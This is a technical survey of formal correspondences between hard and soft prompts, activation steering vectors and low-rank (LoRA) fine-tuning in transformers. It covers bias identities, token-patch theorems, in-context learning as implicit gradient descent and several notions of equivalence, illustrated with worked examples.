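# Formal correspondences between prompting, activation steering and low-rank fine-tuning

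## Prompts, steering vectors and low-rank updates, and what it means to call them equivalent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during pre-training, a first round of training on a very large body of text. Developers usually want to change that behaviour afterwards. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) sorts the methods for doing so by what they change: prompting changes the input, steering changes the activations (the model's internal signals while it runs), and fine-tuning changes the weights.

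Prompting, activation steering and low-rank fine-tuning differ greatly in practice. Anyone can write a prompt, while steering needs access to the inside of the model and fine-tuning needs training data as well. Formally, though, they are closely related, and researchers have used theorems and experiments to translate one into another. These translations matter for judging alignment methods, the kinds of training meant to make a model helpful, honest and unwilling to assist with harm. If a single added vector can reproduce what such training did, the training may have done very little. That would support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment mainly selects a format for abilities the model already had. Whether this inference holds depends on what "reproduce" means, and researchers use the word for several different relations.

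### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. From then on it keeps a vector h of d numbers at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from h and adds the result back to it. In GPT-2 XL, d is 1,600, and in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, it is 12,288. After the last layer, another matrix turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

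A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At each position the layer multiplies h by three matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value. The query at position i, compared with the keys at i and at all earlier positions, fixes how much of each value to bring over:

z_i = Σ_j softmax(q_i · k_j / √d_k)_j · value_j,

where d_k is the length of the query vector. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. In its plain form it computes W_down σ(W_up h + b_up) + b_down, where σ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number in turn. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a gated version, which Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write as W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h): two maps run side by side, and the layer multiplies their results entry by entry.

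Queries, keys, values and the linear steps of the MLP all have the form Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a constant vector called the bias. Some models omit the biases, which is the same as setting b to zero. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the form Wh + b when comparing kinds of intervention.

### The interventions

A hard prompt is a sequence of ordinary tokens P placed before the input X. The model predicts its output from [P; X] without any training or change to its weights. The prompt influences the text after it because the keys and values of its tokens enter the attention sum at every later position.

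A soft prompt goes where a text prompt would but consists of trained vectors instead of words. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a matrix of p vectors in front of the embedded input and train only those vectors, which need not match the embedding of any word. The number of trained parameters is p times the embedding size. For the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model, a soft prompt five tokens long has 20,480 trained parameters.

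Prefix-tuning places trained vectors at every attention layer, whereas a soft prompt places them only at the input layer. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) define the activation at each prefix position as a row of a trained matrix. The model computes the activation at every other position from the current token and everything to its left. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows that with a prefix of length T, the sum above starts at j = −T, and training sets the additional keys and values directly. The prefix positions need no queries because the model never computes anything there. For a table-to-text task, Li and Liang's prefix had about 250,000 parameters, roughly 0.1% of the model. Training the matrix directly was unstable, so they generated it from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network, which they discarded after training.

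A steering vector v is added directly to the residual stream. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule as h′ = h + αv at a chosen layer, where α sets the strength. To obtain a vector, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference between the activations. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. A common variant averages the activations over many prompts of each kind before subtracting. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, instead trained a set of vectors, one at the end of every layer, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

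LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the weights but restricts the change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W₀ and learn an addition to it of the form BA, so that the layer computes

W₀h + BAh.

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often between 1 and 64. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 has about 151 million parameters, while a rank-one update to it has 24,576. B is zero at the start of training, so the model is initially unchanged. After training, one can add BA to W₀ once, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before.

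Full fine-tuning has no such restriction. It can change every weight, so the update can have as many parameters as the model. Post-training means all training after pre-training, including instruction tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. Developers can do any of these with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues trained several of these on GPT-3, along with a version that changes only the biases, so their sizes can be compared. The two steering rows below are calculated from d = 12,288 and GPT-3's 96 layers.

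| Intervention | What changes | Numbers to train on GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | tokens before the input | none |
| Steering vector, one layer | h becomes h + αv | 12,288 |
| Steering vector, every layer | the same, with a separate v per layer | 1.2 million |
| Soft prompt | about 260 trained vectors before the input | 3.2 million |
| LoRA | W becomes W + BA | 4.7 million |
| Biases only | b becomes b + Δb | 14.2 million |
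| Prefix-tuning | trained vectors at about 17 positions in every layer | 20.2 million |
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | 175,255.8 million |

The LoRA figure is the number of parameters in a rank-one update to the query and value matrices of all 96 layers. However, parameter count is a poor guide to performance. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, the prefix with 20.2 million parameters scored 70.1%, and the LoRA update with 4.7 million scored 73.4%.

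### A steering vector is a bias, and a rank-one update is a steering vector of variable strength

The simplest correspondence takes one line. Add v to the output of a map Wh + b, and

(Wh + b) + v = Wh + (b + v).

The right-hand side is the same map with a different bias. The equality holds for every h, so steering and changing the bias agree exactly on every input. Turner and colleagues describe their steering vectors as "virtual bias terms", and Sinii and colleagues define theirs as layer-wise biases. Steering just before the map changes the bias by Wv, because W(h + v) + b = Wh + (b + Wv).

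The identity holds only if the bias and the vector are added at the same place. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that a trained bias is usually added before the residual connection, where a layer's result joins the stream, whereas a steering vector is usually added after it. For example, a bias on the attention output changes what the same layer's MLP receives, but a vector added at the end of the layer does not. The two then give different models, and gradients reach them by different routes in training.

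The bias identity covers steering only when the vector is added at every token position, because a layer applies the same bias at every position. Not all steering methods do this. Turner and colleagues add their vector at only some positions, while ITI, an otherwise similar method, adds its vector at all of them. ReFT, which trains small edits to the activations, changes only the prompt tokens. Adding a vector to only the first few tokens corresponds to a bias that varies with position, which an ordinary bias cannot do.

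Now take a LoRA update of rank one. B has a single column, u, and A has a single row, aᵀ, so the update is uaᵀ and

(W + uaᵀ)h + b = Wh + b + (aᵀh)u.

Because aᵀh is a single number, the update always adds the same direction u, as steering does, but the amount varies with the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image and video generators, likewise describes a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. An update of rank r adds r such directions, each with its own varying weight.

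A steering vector and a rank-one update can give the same output on one input and different outputs on another. Suppose h has two coordinates, W is the identity matrix (which leaves h as it is), and the bias is zero. Take the steering vector v = (0.5, 0) and the rank-one update with u = (1, 0) and a = (0.5, 0). On h = (1, 2), steering gives (1.5, 2). The rank-one update also gives (1.5, 2), because aᵀh = 0.5 and it adds 0.5 times u. On h = (3, 2), steering still adds v and gives (3.5, 2), but aᵀh is now 1.5, so the rank-one update gives (4.5, 2).

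The steering vector and the rank-one update agree only where the first coordinate of h equals 1. Where it equals 0, the update does nothing, and where it is negative, the update pushes in the opposite direction. A test that used only inputs of the form (1, anything) would show no difference between them. A rank-one update reduces to plain steering only when aᵀh takes the same value at every token. If aᵀh merely stays within a narrow range on the texts of interest, a fixed vector approximates the update on those texts but may be far off on others. How much aᵀh varies in a trained model has to be measured.

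### Four senses of "equivalent"

The relation between v and uaᵀ at h = (1, 2) is *input-specific equivalence*, meaning that one change reproduces another's output on one input and has to be recomputed for the next. This is easy to achieve, because for any weight change ΔW to a linear map and any input h, adding the vector ΔWh to the map's output has exactly the same effect as the weight change. On (3, 2), the vector (1.5, 0) would have matched the rank-one update, but it differs from the vector that worked on (1, 2), and computing it requires the update it was supposed to replace.

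In *all-input equivalence*, one fixed change reproduces another's output on every input. The bias identity and the merging of a LoRA update into its weight matrix are both examples.

*First-order equivalence* lies between them and means agreement up to terms that shrink with the square of the size of the change. For example, the function x² rises at a rate of 2 near x = 1, so the first-order estimate after a step of 0.1 is 1.2. The true value is 1.21, an error of 0.01. Halving the step cuts the error to a quarter of that, 0.0025. Adila and colleagues compare steering with fine-tuning in this way, dropping terms in the square of the change to the activations or weights. Kunda and colleagues bound their remainder by half the square of the steering strength, multiplied by a measure of how sharply the activations curve as the strength grows. This bound is small for small changes, but for changes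 as large as those training produces, it depends heavily on the curvature, which one has to measure.

First-order agreement at each input separately does not give one vector that works for all inputs. If both changes in the worked example are shrunk to a tenth of their size, steering adds 0.05 at h = (3, 2) and the rank-one update adds 0.15. The gap shrinks in proportion to the changes, from 1 to 0.1, whereas a first-order match would have reduced it to about 0.01. Kunda and colleagues face the same problem because the term they derive from a weight update depends on the input. They average it over sample activations to get a fixed vector, which adds a second error to that of the first-order approximation. With the original, unshrunk changes, the averaged vector for the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 2) would be (1, 0), which is 0.5 too large for the first input and 0.5 too small for the second.

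Most experiments establish only *behavioural equivalence*, a looser standard that means similar scores on a chosen set of tests, whatever happens inside the model. Two models with the same score may still get different questions wrong, and whether two methods count as equivalent can depend on the tests chosen. In Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 results, full fine-tuning scored 73.8% on WikiSQL and the smaller LoRA 73.4%. Results varied by about half a point from run to run, so the two are equivalent by that test. Training only the biases gave 71.3%, which looks like a real shortfall. But on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the bias-only model scored higher than the fully fine-tuned one, 91.0% to 89.5%.

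All-input equivalence implies the other three, but none of them implies it. Two methods can match on one input but differ on others, match for small changes but differ for large ones, or get the same scores while computing different functions.

### Reach

Equivalence is a relation between two particular changes. Claims about what a whole kind of intervention can or cannot do concern its *reach*, the set of input-output functions that it can produce from a given model.

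Some comparisons of what these methods can express follow from their definitions. Every hard prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors are word embeddings, and every soft prompt is a prefix whose upper-layer vectors are those the model would have computed. Li and Liang set out this ordering and tested part of it by training only the embedding-level vectors on a task of describing restaurants from tables. Their best score was 62.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, against 69.7 for a full prefix. These scores depend on what training found, though, and a method may be able to express a function that training doesn't find.

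LoRA can represent a wider range of weight updates as its rank increases. Hu and colleagues note that it roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning when it is applied to every weight matrix at full rank and the biases are also trained. They do not expect a small rank to suffice for every task, and suggest that it should fall short when adapting a model to a language other than the one it was pre-trained on.

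Reach concerns outputs, so results about internal states must be treated separately. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, almost surely no prompt puts a model into the same internal state as steering does. There are only countably many prompts, so the states they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and steering practically always produces a state between them. The theorem does not settle whether some prompt leads to the same text. Different internal states can lead to the same next token, so a hard prompt may still match a steered model's answers without matching its activations.

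## Proofs that a prompt acts like a change of weights

A prompt does not alter a model's weights, but the model can pick up a task from it. If a prompt lists a few film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", a large language model will often label the next review correctly. This is called in-context learning, and it has led many researchers to suspect that a prompt amounts to a hidden change of weights. The strongest version of this idea is that the model in effect fine-tunes itself on the examples by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The evidence for this in real language models is weak. A more modest version is a theorem. For any prompt and any single token, some small weight change has exactly the same effect as the prompt, though the change differs from token to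 token.

### The gradient-descent account and its critics

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. They start from a linear model y = Wx and N examples (x_i, y_i). One step on the squared error changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ_i (W x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ,

where η sets the size of the step. For a new input x, the prediction therefore changes by −(η/N) Σ_i (W x_i − y_i)(x_i · x). This is a sum over the examples, in which each example contributes its error, weighted by how well its input matches the new one. Attention without the softmax computes a sum of the same form, with x as the query, the x_i as keys and the errors as values. von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weight matrices that make the two sums equal. They also trained a single layer of this kind on random regression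 problems, and its predictions came to match those of a gradient step almost perfectly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better on such problems.

The set-up differs greatly from a language model. It has no softmax, each token holds an input together with its answer, and the network trains only on regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

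Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to language models. They also dropped the softmax, so the attention output becomes (W_0 + ΔW)q, where q is the query, W_0 comes from the input, and ΔW comes from the examples in the prompt. They described in-context learning as "implicit finetuning" and looked for signs of it in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They gave each model up to 32 examples from each of six classification tasks, either in the prompt or as training data for a single pass. Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, the prompt also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. The two methods also moved the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, against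 roughly zero for random changes.

The overlap in corrected answers is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt fixed most of the errors and so would be likely to fix most of those that any other method fixed. On SST-2, a test of telling positive from negative reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the prompt.

The similarity scores have a more serious problem. Dai and colleagues scaled every activation vector to the same length before subtracting the original from the changed one. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, point out that the original vector then doesn't fully cancel, and what remains of it makes the two differences look alike. By their calculation, two unrelated random changes score 0.25 if they are large enough, which is more than either average that Dai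 and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Deutch and colleagues also ran the comparison on untrained models, which cannot learn in context. These models scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five tasks.

Deutch and colleagues also raise a structural objection. A prompt's effect on a layer depends only on the layers below it, whereas a gradient update to that layer also depends on every layer above it. When they tried a version of gradient descent that trains each layer separately, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

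Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the theory shows only that some choice of weights lets a transformer run gradient descent, not that training on ordinary text produces such weights. At the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction of von Oswald and colleagues needs query and key matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. Reordering the examples in a prompt also changes a model's predictions, whereas gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. On LLaMA-7B, Shen and colleagues found in-context learning more sensitive to order even than SGD and Adam, two variants of gradient descent whose results can depend on it. Fine-tuning also needed many more examples than prompting to reach similar accuracy. On AGNews, a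 news classification task, it reached 42% accuracy with 8 examples and 69% with 512, which is comparable to prompting with far fewer.

Shen and colleagues count a training method as equivalent to in-context learning only if the weights it produces from the examples give the same output as the prompt on every test input. This is the previous section's all-input equivalence. The next theorem establishes only input-specific equivalence but needs almost no assumptions.

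### The token-patch theorem

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) keep the softmax and allow any prompt. Their proof relies on the fact that the context reaches a transformer layer's MLP only through attention.

Take a single layer and a single token x, the query token. Let A(x) be the attention output when x stands alone, and A(C, x) the output when the context C comes before it. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix W and adding a bias. If that first step gives the same result with and without the context, so does everything after it. (This ignores the skip connection, the path by which the attention output also bypasses the MLP.)

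The *context vector* is the difference that the context makes to the attention output:

δA = A(C, x) − A(x).

With the context present, the MLP computes W A(C, x) = W A(x) + W δA. To get the same result without the context, one can add a matrix M to W such that (W + M) A(x) = W A(x) + W δA. The term W A(x) cancels, which leaves what Dherin and colleagues call the representation-matching equation:

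M A(x) = W δA.

Many matrices satisfy this equation. It puts one condition on each row of M, namely that the dot product of the row with A(x) equals the corresponding entry of W δA. A row with thousands of entries can meet a single condition in endless ways. Dherin and colleagues therefore look for the smallest M, measured by the sum of its squared entries. They find it with Lagrange multipliers, but a geometric argument also works. Any part of a row that is perpendicular to A(x) makes the row longer without affecting the dot product, so the shortest row points along A(x). If its dot product with A(x) has to be s, the row must be s A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|². Stacking the rows gives

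ΔW = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|².

This is the *token-patch*. It exists whenever A(x) is not zero. It also leaves W's effect unchanged on every vector perpendicular to A(x).

The patch has rank one because all its rows are multiples of the same vector, so it has the form of a LoRA update with r = 1. Its rank does not reflect how much information the prompt carries. A four-word instruction and an entire novel both produce a patch of rank one, because the patch has to give the correct output for only one input vector, and one column times one row is always enough for that. The result does not depend on how attention works. Dherin and colleagues note that it holds equally for recurrent networks, or for any other layer that can take a context.

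### Skip connections and modern architectures

With the skip connection included, and normalisation left out, a layer computes

A(C, x) + W′ g(W A(C, x) + b) + b′,

where g stands for the inner steps of the MLP. The token-patch corrects the middle term. The leading term, however, is still A(x) when the context is missing, so the output falls short by exactly δA. Dherin and colleagues make up the difference by adding δA to the final bias b′. Since a change of bias is the same as steering, the effect of a prompt on one token splits into a rank-one update and a steering vector, both of which one has to recompute for the next token.

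The result extends to a whole model one layer at a time. Once the patched first layer gives the right output, the second layer receives the right input, and one can patch it the same way. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression. Each prompt held pairs (x, y) from a random linear function, followed by a new x for which the model had to predict y. Without the prompt, the patched model's layer outputs differed from the original model's outputs with the prompt by about 10⁻⁶, the size of rounding error.

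Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, noticed that the original treatment of skip connections did not quite match standard transformers, where the MLP also receives the token's own vector and a normalisation step comes first. Their formula needs only the vector f that enters the MLP without the context and the vector g that enters it with the context:

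ΔW = W(g − f) fᵀ / |f|².

The formula holds in any layer and at any position in the text, and it matched the behaviour of a five-layer regression model. The identity works for any two vectors f and g, as long as f is not zero. A suitable patch can therefore make a layer that receives only the final token produce whatever the original layer produced at an earlier position, for a different token.

Gemma and Llama models have no bias b′ to absorb δA. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) found that other weights can absorb it. A Gemma layer has a gated MLP with two input matrices, and each of them gets a rank-one patch of the form above. The layer then normalises the MLP's output to get a vector h, multiplies h entry by entry by a trained scale vector m, and adds the product to the stream. Adding δAᵢ/hᵢ to each entry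 mᵢ supplies the missing δA, provided no entry of h is zero. In Llama and Falcon models, a rank-one change to the last matrix of the MLP supplies it instead.

Goldwaser and colleagues generalise this into a rule. An exact patch exists if the weights at the start of the MLP can compensate for any change in its input, and the weights at the end can produce any desired change in its output. The rule covers nearly all current designs, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. It fails when a layer ends in a normalisation step with a fixed scale, because the output of that step has a limited length while δA can be arbitrarily long. They know of no real model with this design.

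They tested the patches on Gemma 3 1B with a prompt asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. For every new token, they computed new patches to replace the prompt and all the text generated so far. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model produced the same token as the original every time, although it received no context. In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, agreement fell to 87.5% because dividing by small entries of h magnifies rounding errors. A variant that puts most of the correction into a matrix restored agreement to 100%. With Falcon-7B, every token matched without this fix, and the method also worked for prompts containing images on a larger Gemma model.

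### One patch for several queries

A small example shows what happens when one patch has to serve more than one query. Let W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], written row by row. For query 1, the attention output is (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The context vector is then (0, 1), W δA is (2, 1), and the patch is

ΔW = (2, 1)ᵀ (1, 0) = [[2, 0], [1, 0]].

For query 2, the attention output is (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it, as for query 1. Query 1's patch has no effect here because (0, 1) is perpendicular to (1, 0), so query 2 needs its own patch, [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. Adding the two patches gives the static matrix [[2, 1], [1, 0]], which is correct for both queries. For query 3, the attention output is (1, 1) with or without the context.

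| Query | A(x) | A(C, x) | Correct result | With query 1's patch | With the static matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (5, 2) | (6, 2) |

The static matrix doubles the result for query 3, which should have stayed the same. No other matrix would be correct for all three queries either, because a matrix that adds (2, 1) at (1, 0) and (1, 0) at (0, 1) must add their sum, (3, 1), at (1, 1), where the correct addition is zero.

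The same limit applies to vectors of any length d. One fixed matrix can exactly match up to d queries if their attention outputs are linearly independent. It can match further queries only if the effect of the context is a linear function of A(x). Changing the bias as well would make query 3 match, but a fourth query could still fail to match.

The static matrix above also has rank two rather than one, and each additional query can raise the rank by one until it reaches the maximum. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a fixed low-rank LoRA update can replace a prompt. Experiments are needed to show whether one can do so approximately on the inputs people care about.

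Dherin and colleagues choose a fixed matrix Δ by least squares. They compute the exact patch for each query in a set, then find the Δ that minimises Σ_k |Δ A(x_k) − W δA_k|². For the three queries above this gives [[1, 0], [2/3, −1/3]], which spreads the error evenly, so that each result is off by ±(1, 1/3). They tried the method on a one-layer regression model with between 1 and 100 queries, and tested each patch on 100 new ones. With few queries, the patch fitted those and did poorly on others. With more queries, the gap narrowed and the outputs approached those of the model with the full prompt. However, this task is about as favourable to the method as it could be, because the prompt defines the right answer as a linear function of the two numbers in the query.

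Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, applied the method to a language model, Gemma 3 1B. For the matrix part they use the exact least-squares solution,

Δ = (Σ_i W δA_i a_iᵀ)(Σ_i a_i a_iᵀ)⁻¹, with a_i = A(x_i),

which is unique only if the a_i span the whole space. For the vector part, the least-squares solution is the average of the context vectors. Averaging activation differences is also a common way to make steering vectors, so the result gives that habit a justification, at least when the two sets of activations come from running the same text with and without an instruction. In practice, Mazzawi and colleagues work through the layers in small steps and penalise large matrices. Unlike methods that distil a prompt into the weights by training, theirs needs no gradients.

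| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up one of 8 invented pairs | 100% | 99% |
| Look up one of 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

Ten examples were enough for the arithmetic tasks. When the task was to rewrite toxic comments politely, the patch lowered toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, about as much as the instruction did, although its rewrites were less close in meaning to the reference rewrites. The capitals result is much worse, even though the model already contained the facts and the patch only had to convey which question to answer. For the invented pairs, accuracy also dropped sharply when the test questions were worded differently from those used to compute the patch, which Mazzawi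 and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A static patch can thus replace a prompt on inputs similar to those used to compute it. This is behavioural equivalence, and it sometimes holds only for a narrow range of inputs.

### Linear attention, where a fixed conversion is exact

If attention has no softmax, one fixed change can replace a prompt on every input. The attention output for a query q is then

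Σ_j (q · k_j) v_j = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q,

where k_j and v_j are the key and value of token j. The matrix in brackets does not depend on q, and the tokens of a prompt simply add their own terms to it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, store the sum of those terms as an extra constant in each attention layer. The model then treats every later input as if the prompt came before it. The keys and values of the prompt must not depend on the input, so tokens may attend only to earlier ones, as they do in most language models. The method also covers some closer approximations to softmax attention, and the stored constants come to about 1% of the model's parameters.

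The constant has to be a new parameter because the existing attention weights cannot absorb it. Chen and colleagues show this with an input made up entirely of zero vectors. Such an input contributes nothing to the sum, whatever the key and value matrices are, but the prompt's contribution is generally not zero.

Chen and colleagues' impossibility result concerns a single weight change that works for every input, while the token-patch in Dherin and colleagues' theorem changes with the token. It is therefore misleading for Dherin and colleagues to present their theorem as a counterpoint, showing that MLP weights can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly although attention weights cannot. Even with linear attention, the MLP patch depends on the query, and the fixed matrix that does exist belongs in the attention layer. Elsewhere Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, no single fixed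 update seems able to represent a context exactly.

The softmax prevents an exact conversion of this kind in ordinary transformers. It weights each token by an exponential of q · k_j, so the query no longer factors out of the sum. Storing the prompt's keys and values at every layer still preserves the prompt exactly, and turns it into a prefix in the sense of prefix-tuning. But the prefix grows with the prompt, while the stored matrix stays the same size. When Chen and colleagues applied an approximate version of their conversion to GPT-2, the model kept only part of the information in the context.

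### Whether the identity describes learning

One can object that the token-patch theorem is only algebra. Computing the patch requires first running the model with the prompt and recording the result. The patch then rewrites this result as a change of weights, and the next token needs a new patch. The theorem also holds for nonsense prompts and for models with random weights, where nobody would say the model is learning.

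Dherin and colleagues accept much of this. They call the weight changes "implicit" because the model never carries them out, but they still describe them as a learning process. Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time produces a sequence of patched matrices W_0, W_1, W_2, and so on, and they show that each step in it is a step of gradient descent on some loss. They concede that the same is true of any sequence of matrices. If G_i is the change at step i, one can define the loss −trace(G_iᵀW)/h, and a gradient step of size h on it adds exactly G_i. This loss is different at every step and has no minimum. They are interested in what G_i contains, which is a measure of how much the next token of the prompt shifts the attention output.

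Goldwaser and colleagues are less cautious at one point, where they write that the updates are "not merely algebraic rearrangements" because they can be expressed as gradient steps. The remark by Dherin and colleagues undercuts that argument. Goldwaser and colleagues are more careful in their section on limitations, where they write that being able to compress a context into weights does not imply that a transformer actually runs this learning algorithm.

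The gradient steps have a recognisable objective in one case. Dherin and colleagues show that, with linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the patch for a regression prompt reproduces exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error over the examples. This recovers the result of von Oswald and colleagues, with the same restrictions.

The evidence for softmax attention is experimental. In a one-layer model trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues compared the token-patches for a growing prompt with the updates from fine-tuning the same MLP matrix on the same examples, one at a time. Test error fell similarly under both, and the updates pointed in similar directions. With attention, the patch changed less and less as the prompt grew. When they replaced attention with a recurrent network, the patch never settled, and they suggest this explains why recurrent networks are worse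 at in-context learning. But by the patch's formula, its change is proportional to W times the change in the layer's output, so this finding restates in terms of weights that the recurrent layer's output keeps changing as the prompt grows.

The comparison with fine-tuning is more informative, because the algebra doesn't guarantee that the patches will resemble training updates. But it covers only a small model on two-dimensional regression, and it starts from pretrained weights. Untrained models matched the similarity scores that Dai and colleagues reported, so repeating the comparison on an untrained model would help show how much of the agreement comes from learning.

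## Proofs that relate steering to a change of weights

Adding a vector to a layer's activations and changing the layer's weights both alter its output. If the changes are small, one can write out both effects and compare them term by term. Adila and colleagues did this for the gated MLP to show which weight changes steering can imitate, and where in the layer to add the vector. However, the vector needed generally differs from token to token. Kunda and colleagues tried to remove that dependence by turning LoRA updates into fixed steering vectors, and their experiments give an idea of how much is lost by using a fixed vector.

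### Matching the two expansions

Write a_g = W_g h and a_u = W_u h for the two maps that run side by side in a gated MLP, and m = φ(a_g) ⊙ a_u for their product, so that the output is W_d m. Suppose steering changes the input from h to h + Δh. Then a_g changes by W_g Δh and a_u by W_u Δh. By the product rule, and dropping squares of the change, the output changes by

W_d [(φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u) ⊙ W_g Δh + φ(a_g) ⊙ W_u Δh].

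Now leave h alone and change the three matrices by ΔW_g, ΔW_u and ΔW_d. The output changes by

(ΔW_d) m + W_d [(φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u) ⊙ ΔW_g h + φ(a_g) ⊙ ΔW_u h].

The two brackets have the same form, and they are equal if W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. Adila and Cooper's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* gives these conditions for steering to imitate changes to the two input matrices. The term (ΔW_d)m has no counterpart under steering, because a changed output matrix maps the same m to a different output, whereas steering before the MLP can only change m. For example, if an MLP has a single inner unit that W_d writes to the first coordinate of the stream, steering can change the unit's activation but the output stays in that coordinate, while a change to W_d can make the unit write to the second coordinate as well.

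In general, steering before the MLP has an effect of the form A(h)Δh, where A(h) is a matrix that depends on the input. Steering can supply the missing term (ΔW_d)m only if that term lies in the column space of A(h), which is contained in the column space of W_d. Adila and Cooper call this condition very restrictive because it has to hold at every token.

The inner layer of a real MLP is usually several times wider than the residual stream, so W_d can normally reach every direction, unlike in the one-unit example. If the d × d matrix A(h) has an inverse, adding the vector A(h)⁻¹(ΔW_d)m before the MLP supplies the missing term at a single token, to first order. But this vector may be so large that the first-order estimate no longer holds. It also varies with h in a complicated way, so steering before the MLP generally cannot supply the term by a simple rule, such as adding the same vector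 every time.

A one-dimensional example shows the dependence on h. Let all three weights be 1 and let φ leave its input unchanged, so that the MLP computes h². Raising W_g to 1.1 changes the output to 1.1h², an increase of 0.4 at h = 2. The matching conditions cannot both hold here, because they require Δh = 0.2 on one path and Δh = 0 on the other. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and Δh = 0.1 raises the output by 0.41, which matches the effect of the weight change to first order. At h = 4, the weight change adds 1.6, while Δh = 0.1 adds only 0.81.

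### The oracle

To compare places in the layer, Adila and colleagues define an *oracle* steering vector,

δh_oracle = h_FT − h_base,

the difference between the activation in a fully fine-tuned model and the activation at the same place in the base model. Adding it overwrites the base model's activation with the fine-tuned one. This is input-specific equivalence by construction, so the oracle serves only as a target for real steering methods.

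In a follow-up post, *pre MLP steering*, Adila applied the oracle to the attention output of one layer at a time and checked whether the next-token probabilities moved towards those of the fine-tuned model. The task was Winogrande, in which a model chooses one of two words to fill a gap in a sentence. In a Llama model, the oracle had this effect at many layers, most of all in the middle. In a Gemma model, it had little effect at layers after the first, but it did have an effect when Adila applied it after the MLP instead.

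Adila concludes that something inside Gemma's MLP blocks the signal, and first suspected the activation function φ. But the factors that scale the effect of steering, φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u and φ(a_g), had similar sizes in both models, so the cause is still unknown. The same pattern would also appear without any blockage if fine-tuning changed Gemma mainly through its MLP weights, because only an oracle taken after the MLP captures the effect of that layer's fine-tuned MLP weights, including (ΔW_d)m.

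### Steering after the MLP and after the block

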